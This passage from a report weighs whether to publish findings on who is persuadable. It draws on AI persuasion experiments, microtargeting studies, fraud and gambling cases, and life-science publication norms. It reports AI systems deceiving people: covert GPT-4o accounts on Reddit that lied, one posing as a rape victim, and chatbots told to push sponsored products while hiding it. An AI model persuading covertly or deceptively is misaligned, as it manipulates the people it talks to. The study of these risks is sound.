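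Fraudsters also already have easy ways to find persuadable people. Herley argues that scammers tell an absurd story about West African riches because it makes most people delete the email. The fraudster then spends time only on the few who reply. A finding about who is persuadable helps this fraudster only if it distinguishes between those who reply. If trusting people are the ones who reply, knowing that trust matters adds nothing. The finding would also have to improve on past behaviour as a predictor, since Herley suggests that people who have fallen for one such scam may be more likely to fall for a related one that offers to recover their money.

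### Experiments on choosing what to say

The best-known experiments on microtargeting test tailoring, so they can't measure the gain from selection. The two gains can be very different. Suppose a chatbot moves Carla's opinion by 10 points with facts and 8 with a story, and Anna's by 1 point with facts and 0 with a story. Facts work best for both, so tailoring gains nothing, but a persuader who can talk to only one of them moves opinion 9 points more by choosing Carla.

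In two of the experiments, a model chose which existing advert to show each person. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues published one of them in 2023, and MIT News' *Study* describes its two stages. In the first, more than 23,000 people saw either basic information or one of many video adverts about a US immigration bill or universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advert would work best for whom. In the second, they showed more than 5,000 new people basic information, the best single advert, a random advert, or the advert the model chose for them using one to four of their characteristics. Jacobs-Harukawa, in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, ran a similar experiment with five anti-Biden adverts on a single day shortly before the 2020 US election. The first 1,416 people saw a random advert, and the next 845 saw the advert that a random forest predicted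 would hurt Biden most with them.

In the others, a language model wrote the words:

- Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each reader and had it write a 200-word message on one of four political issues. Hackenburg and Margetts recruited 8,587 people.
- Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 sent each person a generic message or a customised one, or held one of two kinds of six-turn conversation.
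- Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate GPT-4 or each other for about ten minutes. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.
- Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in 2025, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK. They tried three ways of using personal data: in the model's instructions, in its training, and in a second model that chose the most persuasive of several replies.
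- Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot built on DeepSeek-V3. The chatbot knew nothing about the person, or knew their demographics, their view of the risks, or both.

| Experiment (all test tailoring) | Compared with | Result of using personal data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tappin and colleagues | Best single advert | Effect up to 70% larger |
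| Jacobs-Harukawa | Random advert | Dislike of Biden 8.7 points higher among unaligned people who had not yet voted; negligible among partisans |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Best generic message | Shift of 4.83 points instead of 6.20 (P = 0.226) |
| Argyle and colleagues | Generic message | No clear gain; the treatments shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 without the data | Odds of greater agreement 48.7% higher (P = 0.07) |
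| Hackenburg and colleagues | Same methods without the data | 0.43 points more, on top of 8.5 |
| Xi and colleagues | Chatbot without the data | A gain only with both kinds of data, mainly among people with positive views of the risks |

Tappin and colleagues' 70%, the most impressive figure, is a relative gain. If the best single advert moved people by 2 points, targeted adverts would move them by 3.4. The benefit also differed a lot between the two policies. Matching adverts to one characteristic, such as party, worked as well as matching them to several, so a campaign would have had little use for an AI system that discovered subtler characteristics.

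Jacobs-Harukawa's result is more fragile. A random advert is easier to beat than the best one, and the comparison is between people who took the survey at different times of day. Including unaligned people who had already voted reduces the estimate to 5.4 points, and the estimate then depends on how one measures dislike. In the experiment, the choice of advert mattered more for unaligned voters, but this doesn't show that they were easier to persuade, because every group saw an advert.

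The GPT-4 message experiment is now mostly of historical interest because the model is so old. Its most useful result came from a group whose messages GPT-4 had tailored to the wrong characteristics. Their opinions shifted by 3.12 points, about half as much as with the best generic message, so a persuader with inaccurate data could do worse than one with none. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe, or reduced each group to a stereotype. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they also say that their result doesn't rule out AI making personalised persuasion work.

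People often cite the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues as evidence that personal data can make messages more persuasive. The original article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reports a calculation error and corrects the value to 0.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from odds 2.9% lower to odds 127.6% higher, so the experiment can't rule out either no effect or a very large one. GPT-4 with personal data still beat human opponents, but that could be due to GPT-4 rather than the data. Xi and colleagues had already cited the original result as evidence for personalisation, and other papers probably have too.

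The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues was large enough to estimate the benefit precisely. Using personal data added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no single method of using it added more than 1 point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. A persuader would gain about five times as much from that instruction as from the researchers' use of personal data.

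Xi and colleagues' result fits this pattern. The chatbot improved attitudes to genetically modified food in every group, whatever personal data it had. Personal data increased the improvement in one of three versions, and mainly in one subgroup, so this result needs to be replicated. If the increase is real, it would help a persuader most with people who already saw the risks favourably, and they are the least useful people to persuade.

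Some psychologists have found clearer benefits. In Matz, Teeny and colleagues' *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), with 1,788 participants, messages that ChatGPT fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more influential than generic ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports small but consistent benefits from matching political adverts to personality, equivalent in a simulation to about 2,490 extra people persuaded out of every 100,000. But the simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate the advert as persuasive, and Nai and colleagues' results for extraverts suggest that such ratings can be a poor guide to who changes their mind. Warnings may not help much. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues tested pop-ups in three studies in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive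 advantage* (2025), and the matched adverts kept their advantage.

Tailoring messages to a profile probably adds little in a conversation, because a chatbot can learn what it needs from what the person says. Someone who worries about the cost of a policy will usually bring it up, and the chatbot can then answer the objection. Selection can't rely on the conversation, because the persuader has to choose whom to target before it starts.

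### Whether cheap conversation makes selection less useful

A campaign with ten canvassers has to choose whom they talk to, but one with a language model can talk to everyone who is willing. The model is also now likely to be more persuasive than the canvassers, at least in text.

This is recent. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between language models and people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which used newer models, AI shifted political attitudes by about 14 points. The human persuaders did much less well, although the best of them could win up to £1,000:

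| Persuader | Shift in attitude, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of 56 returned) | 9.7 |

AI's advantage came mainly from giving more information. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

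A campaign can gain from using AI without knowing who is persuadable. AI had a significant advantage in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. In their first experiment, it beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, nearly three times the 1.6 points gained from selection in the invented example. For a campaign that still relies on people, switching to AI could easily matter more than any finding about voters.

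The fraud example shows how the price of an approach changes the value of selection. With the same test and 1% of people willing to pay 100, the profit or loss for every 100,000 people is:

| Cost of each approach | Approaching everyone | Approaching only flagged people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −900,000 | −45,000 |
| 2 | −100,000 | +39,000 |
| 0.50 | +50,000 | +54,750 |
| 0.05 | +95,000 | +59,475 |

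If an approach costs less than about 0.45, using the test reduces the fraudster's profit, because the income lost from missed victims exceeds the money saved on wasted approaches. Herley likewise argues that spammers have no reason to limit whom they approach if an approach costs nothing. This is bad for the public, since a fraud that needed careful selection can now be tried on everyone, but it also means that suppressing a finding about persuadable people would do less to prevent that fraud.

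But writing messages is only part of the cost. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that cost is the main thing that limits criminals, and that much of it comes after the victim has given in. Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover fraud, so the criminal has to recruit people to move the money on quickly. Language models don't remove the need for these recruits. Defenders also easily notice mass attacks, and a fraudster who approaches everyone will eventually approach someone who reports the account. Avoiding wary people may become the main reason to select targets, and a finding about who resists persuasion would be as useful for that as one about who gives in.

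More persuasive AI could also increase the gain per person. If the spread stays at 60% of the average effect, an average of 13.9 points comes with a spread of 8.3. Choosing the top tenth with a correlation of 0.3 would then add 4.4 points instead of 1.6. Whether the spread grows with the average in this way is unknown.

Attention may be the hardest thing for a persuader to get. The conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Suppose only 2% of strangers answer a message, and those who do shift by 5 points. The average effect per message is then 0.1 points. A finding that helps the persuader choose persuadable people might raise it by a third, to 0.13. A finding that identifies people three times as likely to answer would raise it to 0.3, if they are just as persuadable. A release committee that worries only about persuadability could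 overlook the more useful part of its data, the record of who replies to whom.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

There are few studies of real targeting, because campaigns and fraudsters rarely let researchers choose at random whom they approach. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of whom they select. About 13,500 Americans installed a tool that recorded the adverts they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers identified 59,771 adverts meant to discourage voting, all from sponsors who had not reported their campaigns to the authorities. These adverts went most often to non-white people in battleground states who lived in counties where minorities were the majority.

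Kim and colleagues then used official voting records to compare turnout between people who had seen such adverts and people who had not. After they balanced the groups on 35 characteristics, turnout was about 1.9% lower among those who had seen the adverts. In a stricter comparison, which excluded anyone without an exact match on all 35, the difference was 5.7%. Neither comparison was an experiment, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, such as interest in the election.

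Even if the adverts did reduce turnout, the study does not measure how much targeting added, because it has no comparison with the same adverts shown to people chosen at random. Persuadability also seems to have had little to do with who was targeted. One Russian organisation used Facebook's ready-made interest categories, such as "Martin Luther King, Jr.", to reach African Americans whose votes it wanted to prevent. It could do this by guessing how people would vote, without any finding about who was easy to influence.

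Kim and colleagues also cite a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but affected some groups differently from others. Selection is most valuable in this situation, as with the insurer's clients, because an untargeted campaign achieves nothing.

The field evidence on conversations with AI conflicts. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, reviews it. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and the accounts did better than about 98% of real users. In OpenAI's own test of arguments like those on the forum, GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile. The accounts also lied, in one case posing as a rape victim. An ethics committee would normally forbid such lies, so laboratory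 experiments may underestimate what an unscrupulous persuader could do.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion by an AI assistant barely changed people's views on universal basic income. Linch concludes that AI is probably better than an ordinary person but worse than a typical professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and holding attention. Linch bases this on the apparent lack of large effects in the world, but successful covert persuasion would be hard to see.

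In the 2026 experiments, the closest test of real behaviour was a request for donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. Linch objects that people may behave differently when more than a pound is at stake. The objection is fair, and it is especially important for anyone who wants to apply the result to fraud.

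Targeting also becomes less valuable over time. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the extra effect from selection fades at the same rate, the 1.6 points in the example would shrink to about 0.2. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after one month. A campaign would therefore have to reach persuadable voters shortly before they vote or keep talking to them, but a fraudster needs the effect to last only until the victim pays.

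Companies probably have the best evidence on targeting gains. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a platform that sells products can see whether people bought them and keep improving its targeting, whereas a political campaign can rarely find out how anyone voted. An online shop could withhold its adverts from some customers at random and measure its targeting gain within weeks.

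## Asking who would use the finding, for harm and for protection

How much a finding helps someone depends on what they already have. An online casino that tracks every bet gains little from reading that trusting people are easier to persuade. A charity that warns pensioners about fraud but has no data of its own might gain a lot. Anyone deciding whether to release a finding therefore needs a rough idea of what fraudsters, campaigns, sellers and groups that protect people can already do.

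### Fraudsters

From July 2008 to July 2017, employees in one unit of Epsilon, one of the largest marketing companies in the world, knowingly sold fraudsters lists of people likely to answer their letters. The company admitted this in January 2021 and agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for the victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees To Pay $150 Million For Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*.

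According to the criminal charge in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Epsilon Data Management, LLC* (2021), Epsilon had about 2,000 clients at any time, who gave it records of their dealings with consumers. Its models analysed one client's records together with those of other clients to find more people who were likely to respond, and this service was much the same for honest and dishonest clients.

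The unit that served the fraudsters brought in only about 1% of Epsilon's revenue. Some of its clients sent form letters claiming to be from a psychic who had seen a vision about the reader. Others told thousands of people that each had won a large prize and could collect it by paying a small fee. Many of the people on these lists, whom employees called "opportunity seekers", were elderly and vulnerable.

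Epsilon's models used records of what people had done, so they didn't require a theory of personality. They didn't require a comparison group either, because people send a fee for an imaginary prize only after getting the letter. A list of people who paid is therefore a list of people whom the letter affected.

Two employees later stood trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* reports that they sold nearly 100 lists to a single client, who used them to take more than $23.7 million from more than 218,000 people. The average loss was about $109 per victim, but more than 12,000 people had paid this one scheme over 20 times each. In all, the unit sold fraudsters the data of more than 30 million Americans.

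The knowledge also remained available after the schemes that produced it had ended. In November 2014, a federal court ordered the psychic client to stop. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charge, an Epsilon employee offered another prospective client a model built on the closed scheme's victim list eleven months later. Other data came from legitimate businesses and charities with many elderly customers and members, so a list of generous donors could help someone choose whom to cheat.

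Epsilon could easily have refused to sell. In 2017, its employees noticed that a new sweepstakes client used Gmail addresses and a private mailbox, and had registered its name within the past 60 days. They sold the client 5,000 names and later arranged for it to receive another 24,000. One employee made sure the client never owed Epsilon much money, in case the authorities shut the client down.

A jury convicted the two employees, Robert Reger and David Lytle, of conspiracy and fraud. In 2024, a judge sentenced Reger to 120 months in prison and Lytle to 48. A former vice president had pleaded guilty in 2018, according to The NonProfit Times' *Ex-Epsilon Executives Found Guilty In Fraud Case*. Konieczny (2026), in *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions*, reports that the two men asked an appeal court in January 2026 to overturn the verdicts, and that the judges questioned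 the conspiracy case against one of them. In 2021, a second data supplier, KBM Group, made an agreement similar to Epsilon's, and the U.S. Department of Justice puts the two companies' combined payments at $191 million.

A published sentence about trust in AI is of almost no use to a fraudster who has a supplier like Epsilon. Past payments are a far better guide to who will pay, and the supplier's list includes addresses. But the prosecutions have probably made such lists harder to buy, at least from large American companies, which makes substitutes more valuable to fraudsters who have lost their supplier or never had one. An openly published dataset of who had paid fraudsters would be such a substitute, and its publisher, unlike Epsilon, could not refuse anyone access.

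### Political campaigns

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on American campaigns, is the usual example of people misusing published psychology. The psychology came from Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel's *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), which showed that Facebook Likes can be used to predict a person's private traits. The study used the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, many of whom had also taken psychological tests through myPersonality, a Facebook app that Stillwell launched in 2007.

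Kosinski and colleagues built a model that, given one Democrat and one Republican, could tell which was which 85% of the time. It was weaker on personality, where the correlation between predicted and tested scores ranged from about 0.3 for conscientiousness to 0.43 for openness. The researchers warned that companies and governments could use such methods to infer things people had not meant to share.

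Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, where myPersonality was based, then began working with Cambridge Analytica's parent company. Talks about involving the myPersonality researchers broke down, and in 2014 Kogan built a separate quiz app. It collected data from quiz-takers and their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's later estimate. Cambridge Analytica's project copied the published idea but gathered its own data. The myPersonality data leaked separately. In 2018, New Scientist reported that a working password for a dataset covering about three million users had been on a public code-sharing site for around four years.

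There is much less evidence that the copied idea worked. In October 2020, the UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, wrote to Parliament with the results of a long investigation. The company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available software. Its models had some success with the people whose data trained them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and some of its staff were sceptical. Denham also thought its advertised 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults might be an exaggeration. The investigation did not measure whether any advert changed a vote.

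A short calculation shows why the gain was probably small even if the models worked as well as the 2013 study suggests. That study predicted personality, and a campaign would still need a link from personality to persuadability. Suppose that extraversion has a correlation of 0.1 with how far an advert moves someone, and that Likes predict extraversion with a correlation of 0.4. If Likes contain no other information about persuadability, the predictions have a correlation of only 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 with the advert's effect. With a spread of 3 points between people, approaching the top tenth adds

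0.04 × 3 × 1.755 ≈ 0.2 points

The spread for adverts is probably smaller than 3 points, which would reduce the gain further.

The harm to people's privacy was much larger than that gain. A publication can prompt someone to collect data on tens of millions of people even if the resulting model hardly helps them persuade anyone. A reviewer who had judged the 2013 study only by its targeting gain would have missed this harm. But withholding the study might not have prevented the harm, since the methods were ordinary and many people at the time were interested in what Facebook data could reveal.

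Well-funded campaigns now have their own experiments, which are more useful to them than personality predictions. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every advertising experiment that American campaigns ran on one testing platform, Swayable, in 2018 and 2020. There were 146 experiments, which tested 617 adverts from 51 campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents. Some adverts were noticeably more persuasive than others, though the differences were small. Common theories about what makes an advert persuasive were of limited use in predicting which would do best, and what helped in one context often didn't in another.

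A campaign that wants to know which advert works should test its adverts instead of relying on published generalisations. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing mainly benefits campaigns with enough money to show the winning advert widely.

These experiments compared adverts, and their average of about 3,400 respondents is a small sample for comparing people. But a company holding half a million responses could pool them and look for groups that were persuaded more than others. Few academic researchers could afford to do this. If the company found such groups, it would have no obligation to publish.

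### Sellers

*RTM v Bonne Terre*, an English court case, shows in unusual detail what a seller can know about a customer. RTM, a problem gambler whose name the court withheld, sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming over its conduct between 2017 and 2019. He said it had unlawfully tracked him, used his data and sent him targeted marketing, which made him gamble and lose more.

Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* reports evidence that the company kept around 500 data points on each customer and updated them in real time. The company used them to group customers for marketing and to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer will do next. Computer Weekly quotes the trial judge describing "something of a continuous feedback loop" in which customers' responses to marketing informed further marketing.

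RTM's lawyers said the records showed a prolific gambler of potentially very high value to the business. That description would fit both a rich person who enjoys betting and an addict who can't stop. As with Meta's scam adverts, a system can favour vulnerable people simply because they respond.

In January 2025, the High Court ruled in RTM's favour. The judge held that RTM had not validly consented, partly because his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. Three appeal judges overturned the ruling in April 2026. The test of consent is objective, according to the Court of Appeal's summary of the decision, *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026). A company has to show that the customer clearly agreed and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to show what was in the customer's mind. Neither the customer's vulnerability nor the company's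 knowledge of the gambling problem affects whether the consent is valid. The customer's legal capacity to decide still matters, according to SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case*.

The Court of Appeal also held that the trial judge should not have found that the company used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing, and that the judge was wrong to treat the company's profiling as necessarily unlawful. It sent the case back to the High Court. The case is therefore good evidence of the data a seller may hold, but it has not established that the company exploited RTM's addiction. RTM has appealed further, partly on whether consent has a subjective element. The UK Supreme Court gave permission for part of this appeal on 28 September 2026 (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026).

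Other gamblers may have similar complaints. Researchers found that 86% of UK-licensed gambling websites breached data protection law (Swansea University, *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds*, 2026). But suing is difficult. In November 2026, the High Court dismissed a family's negligence claim against Betfair's operator and refused to turn the gambling regulator's code into a duty of care (Tupikova, *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair*, 2026).

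#### Selling through a chatbot

Sellers may soon have less need to know who is persuadable, because chatbots can influence many of the people who use them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi and colleagues, measures how many in experiments with e-books. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A fifth of the books were sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

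| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy at spotting promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

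Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade raised the figure by 34 points. The results were similar for all five models. The persuasive chatbots praised the sponsored books, described the other books flatly and added warnings about them. This treatment of the other books was more strongly associated with success than praise was, but the models chose when to use it, so the experiment can't show that it caused the success.

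The sponsored books were chosen at random, and the researchers gave the chatbots no finding about who was easy to influence. The chatbots still did some tailoring without outside data, often linking a sponsored book to tastes the reader had mentioned. Choosing the most susceptible tenth of people in the advisor experiments would add about 7 points. The two figures measure different outcomes, but they suggest that a shop would gain much more from one line of instructions than from a psychology paper.

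Some participants did mind when they learned which books were sponsored. The share who preferred their book to a dollar then fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, and didn't change significantly in the search group. A shop worried about complaints could use a finding about persuadability to decide whom to leave alone, though it would learn more from its own refunds.

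### Protectors

Protectors often don't need to choose whom to protect. A warning in a banking app, for example, costs almost nothing per customer, so the bank can show it to everyone. A finding about who is most persuadable becomes useful to protectors when protecting each person is expensive.

Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 customers will fall for a fraud this year. The bank can afford to have trained staff phone 10,000 customers, and a call saves one potential victim in four. Phoning customers at random reaches 100 potential victims and saves 25. If people with a certain trait are twice as likely as the average customer to be victims, making all 10,000 calls to people with that trait reaches 200 and saves 50.

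The example assumes that a warning call works equally well for everyone, which may be wrong. The people who are easiest to defraud may not be the people a warning helps most. Someone whose memory is failing may be very easy to deceive and may forget the warning by the next day. A finding about who is persuadable can therefore help a fraudster directly, but a protector needs a second study to learn how to use it well. The bank could run one by randomly withholding calls from some of the customers it planned to phone, then comparing how much the calls reduced losses among people with and without the trait.

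#### Training people to resist

*Train Yourself as an LLM* tests LLMimic, an exercise that takes about 15 minutes and works without selecting who takes part. Participants act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, then imitate example answers, then choose whichever of two answers a scoring system rates higher. Along the way, they see examples of manipulative text and of how a model uses emotion and personal details to persuade. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

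Participants who did the exercise had 42% lower odds of being persuaded in the conversation that followed (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). In the comparison group, 32.4% agreed to pay a chatbot that asked for money without giving a cause. If the odds ratio holds for this request, the exercise would reduce that share to about 22%, with a confidence interval from 14% to 32%, and a reduction to only 32% would hardly justify the exercise.

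The exercise also made people less likely to donate to a charity or take a hotel recommendation, so it may have created a general resistance instead of an ability to recognise fraud. Such resistance would be harmful if the next chatbot were encouraging someone to take their medicine. One result does suggest some discernment. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had done the exercise promised the charity more than the comparison group did ($72 against $63) and the scam-like chatbot less ($43 against $61). The groups were small, though, and the money was imaginary.

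Participants' AI literacy scores rose, but this didn't explain why they were harder to persuade. The researchers have not yet tested how long the resistance lasts. For people trying to protect others, the exercise's main advantage is that a school or employer could give it to everyone without knowing who needs it.

#### Warning older people about fraud

Older people are frequent targets of fraud by phone and post, and a warning can help even those who have already lost money. In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), Scheibe, Notthoff and colleagues warned some past victims about a particular scam and others about a different one. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who had worked in telemarketing phoned them and pitched a mock version of the first scam. Both warnings made people less likely to accept outright. The warning about that scam led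 to more flat refusals, but its effect faded over time.

Scheibe and colleagues chose people to warn because they had paid fraudsters before, which is also what made Epsilon's lists valuable. The fund for Epsilon's victims also relied on knowing who they were, since its administrator contacted identified victims directly. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that the fund returned $122 million to more than 200,000 people, or about $600 each. Records of past victims are dangerous if fraudsters get them, but destroying all the records would make it harder to warn or repay victims.

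Labels seem to protect people less well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the warning and the "Sponsored" labels together reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants may have noticed the labels but not applied them to what the chatbot said.

#### Safeguards for distressed chatbot users

An AI company can see signs of distress as a user types. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It worked with clinicians to improve the model's replies and reported 65 to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies across several areas of mental health. OpenAI set the standard and measured the improvement itself, and better replies don't necessarily mean fewer people came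 to harm.

Such a safeguard depends on what someone has just written, so a finding that links distress to age or personality would add little to it. Published research can still help smaller companies with too few users to study rare problems, and help outsiders write tests for chatbots.

The safeguard can also be hazardous. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are in crisis, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,350 people in crisis and about 9,985 others, so roughly one flagged user in eight is in crisis. That is accurate enough for showing a helpline number, since a false alarm only briefly irritates the user. But someone who stole the list of flagged accounts would find people in crisis 79 times as often as by picking users at random. A company can reduce this risk by deleting each score after using it for the reply.

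### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

One argument for publishing findings about persuadability is that the most powerful persuaders already have better ones. Epsilon had its clients' records, Sky Betting had its 500 data points, and campaigns had their own experiments. If academics don't publish, these organisations lose nothing, while regulators, charities and the public remain ignorant. Much of what outsiders know about such private data comes from court cases and leaks. RTM's lawyers told Computer Weekly that the data he first obtained was only a small part of what Sky Betting disclosed once he sued.

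The reply is that although large companies may gain nothing from a publication, an attacker such as a fraudster working alone, with no customer records or experiments, could gain a lot. Herley's argument about rare victims supports this, since it implies that a newcomer can't afford to collect the examples needed to recognise them. AI agents strengthen the reply, because someone who couldn't have analysed a public dataset in 2020 can now ask an agent to do it.

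*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication helps attackers more if they would not otherwise have found the knowledge and can use it. It helps defenders more if it brings in people who can look for a solution, if a good solution exists, and if the solution spreads easily. It is often better to disclose a software flaw, because a developer can write a patch and send it to every computer. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume the same of their own work, because weaknesses in how people and institutions behave are much harder to fix.

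Persuadability is a weakness that nobody can patch. The best protective results in this section come from an exercise whose effect may not last and a warning whose effect fades. Publishing a finding won't make trusting people less trusting, and a fraudster can use it for as long as it stays true, so on this point the comparison favours secrecy.

The other considerations favour publication more often than one might expect. Small defenders gain from publication as small fraudsters do, because both lack data of their own. The objection that publication helps small bad actors is weak in politics, where a campaign needs money to exploit what it learns. It is stronger for fraud, because one person can make a living from a few victims.

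Whether a finding is more useful for harm or for protection depends largely on who can learn the trait it describes. A bank or a charity can ask its clients how far they trust chatbots, and many will answer. A fraudster can't easily ask strangers that, so a finding about trust is more useful to people who already have a relationship with those at risk. A finding about age or past donations is more useful to fraudsters, who can buy those details. A reviewer could compare what it would cost a stranger to learn the trait for 10,000 people with what it would cost a bank to learn it for its own customers.

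The form of a finding matters as much as its subject. The estimates below are rough, but they show how differently the same publication can affect different users.

| User | What they already have | What a general statement adds | What a dataset of who paid fraudsters adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudster with a supplier of lists | Names of past payers | Almost nothing | A little |
| Fraudster starting out | Mass messages and guesswork | A little, if strangers can see the trait | Possibly the difference between loss and profit |
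| Large seller or platform | Its customers' behaviour | Almost nothing | Little, for honest selling |
| Well-funded campaign | Its own experiments | A little | Almost nothing |
| Large bank | Its own fraud cases | A little | Some, from cases at other banks |
| Small charity or local bank | Contact with its clients | A reason to ask new questions | A lot, if it can find someone to analyse the data |

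These estimates support publishing most general statements, because attackers gain little from them and small defenders at least learn what to ask. They do not support openly releasing data on who paid fraudsters, because small charities and new fraudsters would both be among those who gain most. A charity can apply for access and explain why it needs the data, but most fraudsters would find it hard to do that honestly.

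## Checking which research and targeting rules apply

The life sciences have the best-developed norms for publishing hazardous findings, because their researchers and editors have had to decide whether to publish results that might help someone cause an epidemic. Few of those norms cover research on human behaviour, so a researcher faces few rules on publishing a finding about who is most persuadable. More rules apply to a company that wants to act on the finding.

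### Three publication decisions in the life sciences

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had altered the mousepox virus, a relative of the smallpox virus, and that it killed even vaccinated mice. Readers worried that someone could alter smallpox in the same way.

As Lewis and colleagues recount, the Australian government favoured publication partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Others thought the paper could only help attackers. A second team at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. Some experts credit the paper with showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox and with prompting work on drugs to treat it.

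The dispute over H5N1 bird flu began ten years later. H5N1 has killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily from person to person. In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the virus contagious among mammals. Another virologist, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reached a similar conclusion by a different method.

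A US advisory board recommended against publishing the two papers in full, but Fouchier had already presented the work, and the argument over secrecy then made it famous. The Dutch government tried to use export controls, and influenza researchers paused this kind of work. Both papers appeared in 2012 after a long series of international meetings. The US government also began to vet such proposals before funding them, when it is much easier to intervene.

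In 2013, researchers reported a new botulinum toxin, type H, which existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They published their papers but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence, with the journal's agreement, because nobody yet had a treatment. Without the sequence, few other groups could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less new than reported and that existing antitoxins worked against it.

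Of these cases, botulinum toxin H is most like a finding about persuadable people, because the finding itself was in doubt. If Carrillo and colleagues had withheld the Talk2AI data to keep them from fraudsters, nobody could check whether the link between trust and persuasion holds up in a fairer test, and people might go on believing a false finding.

#### The three recommendations

Lewis and colleagues recommend that researchers anticipate hazards before starting the work, judge how much the information would help good and bad actors, and release it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

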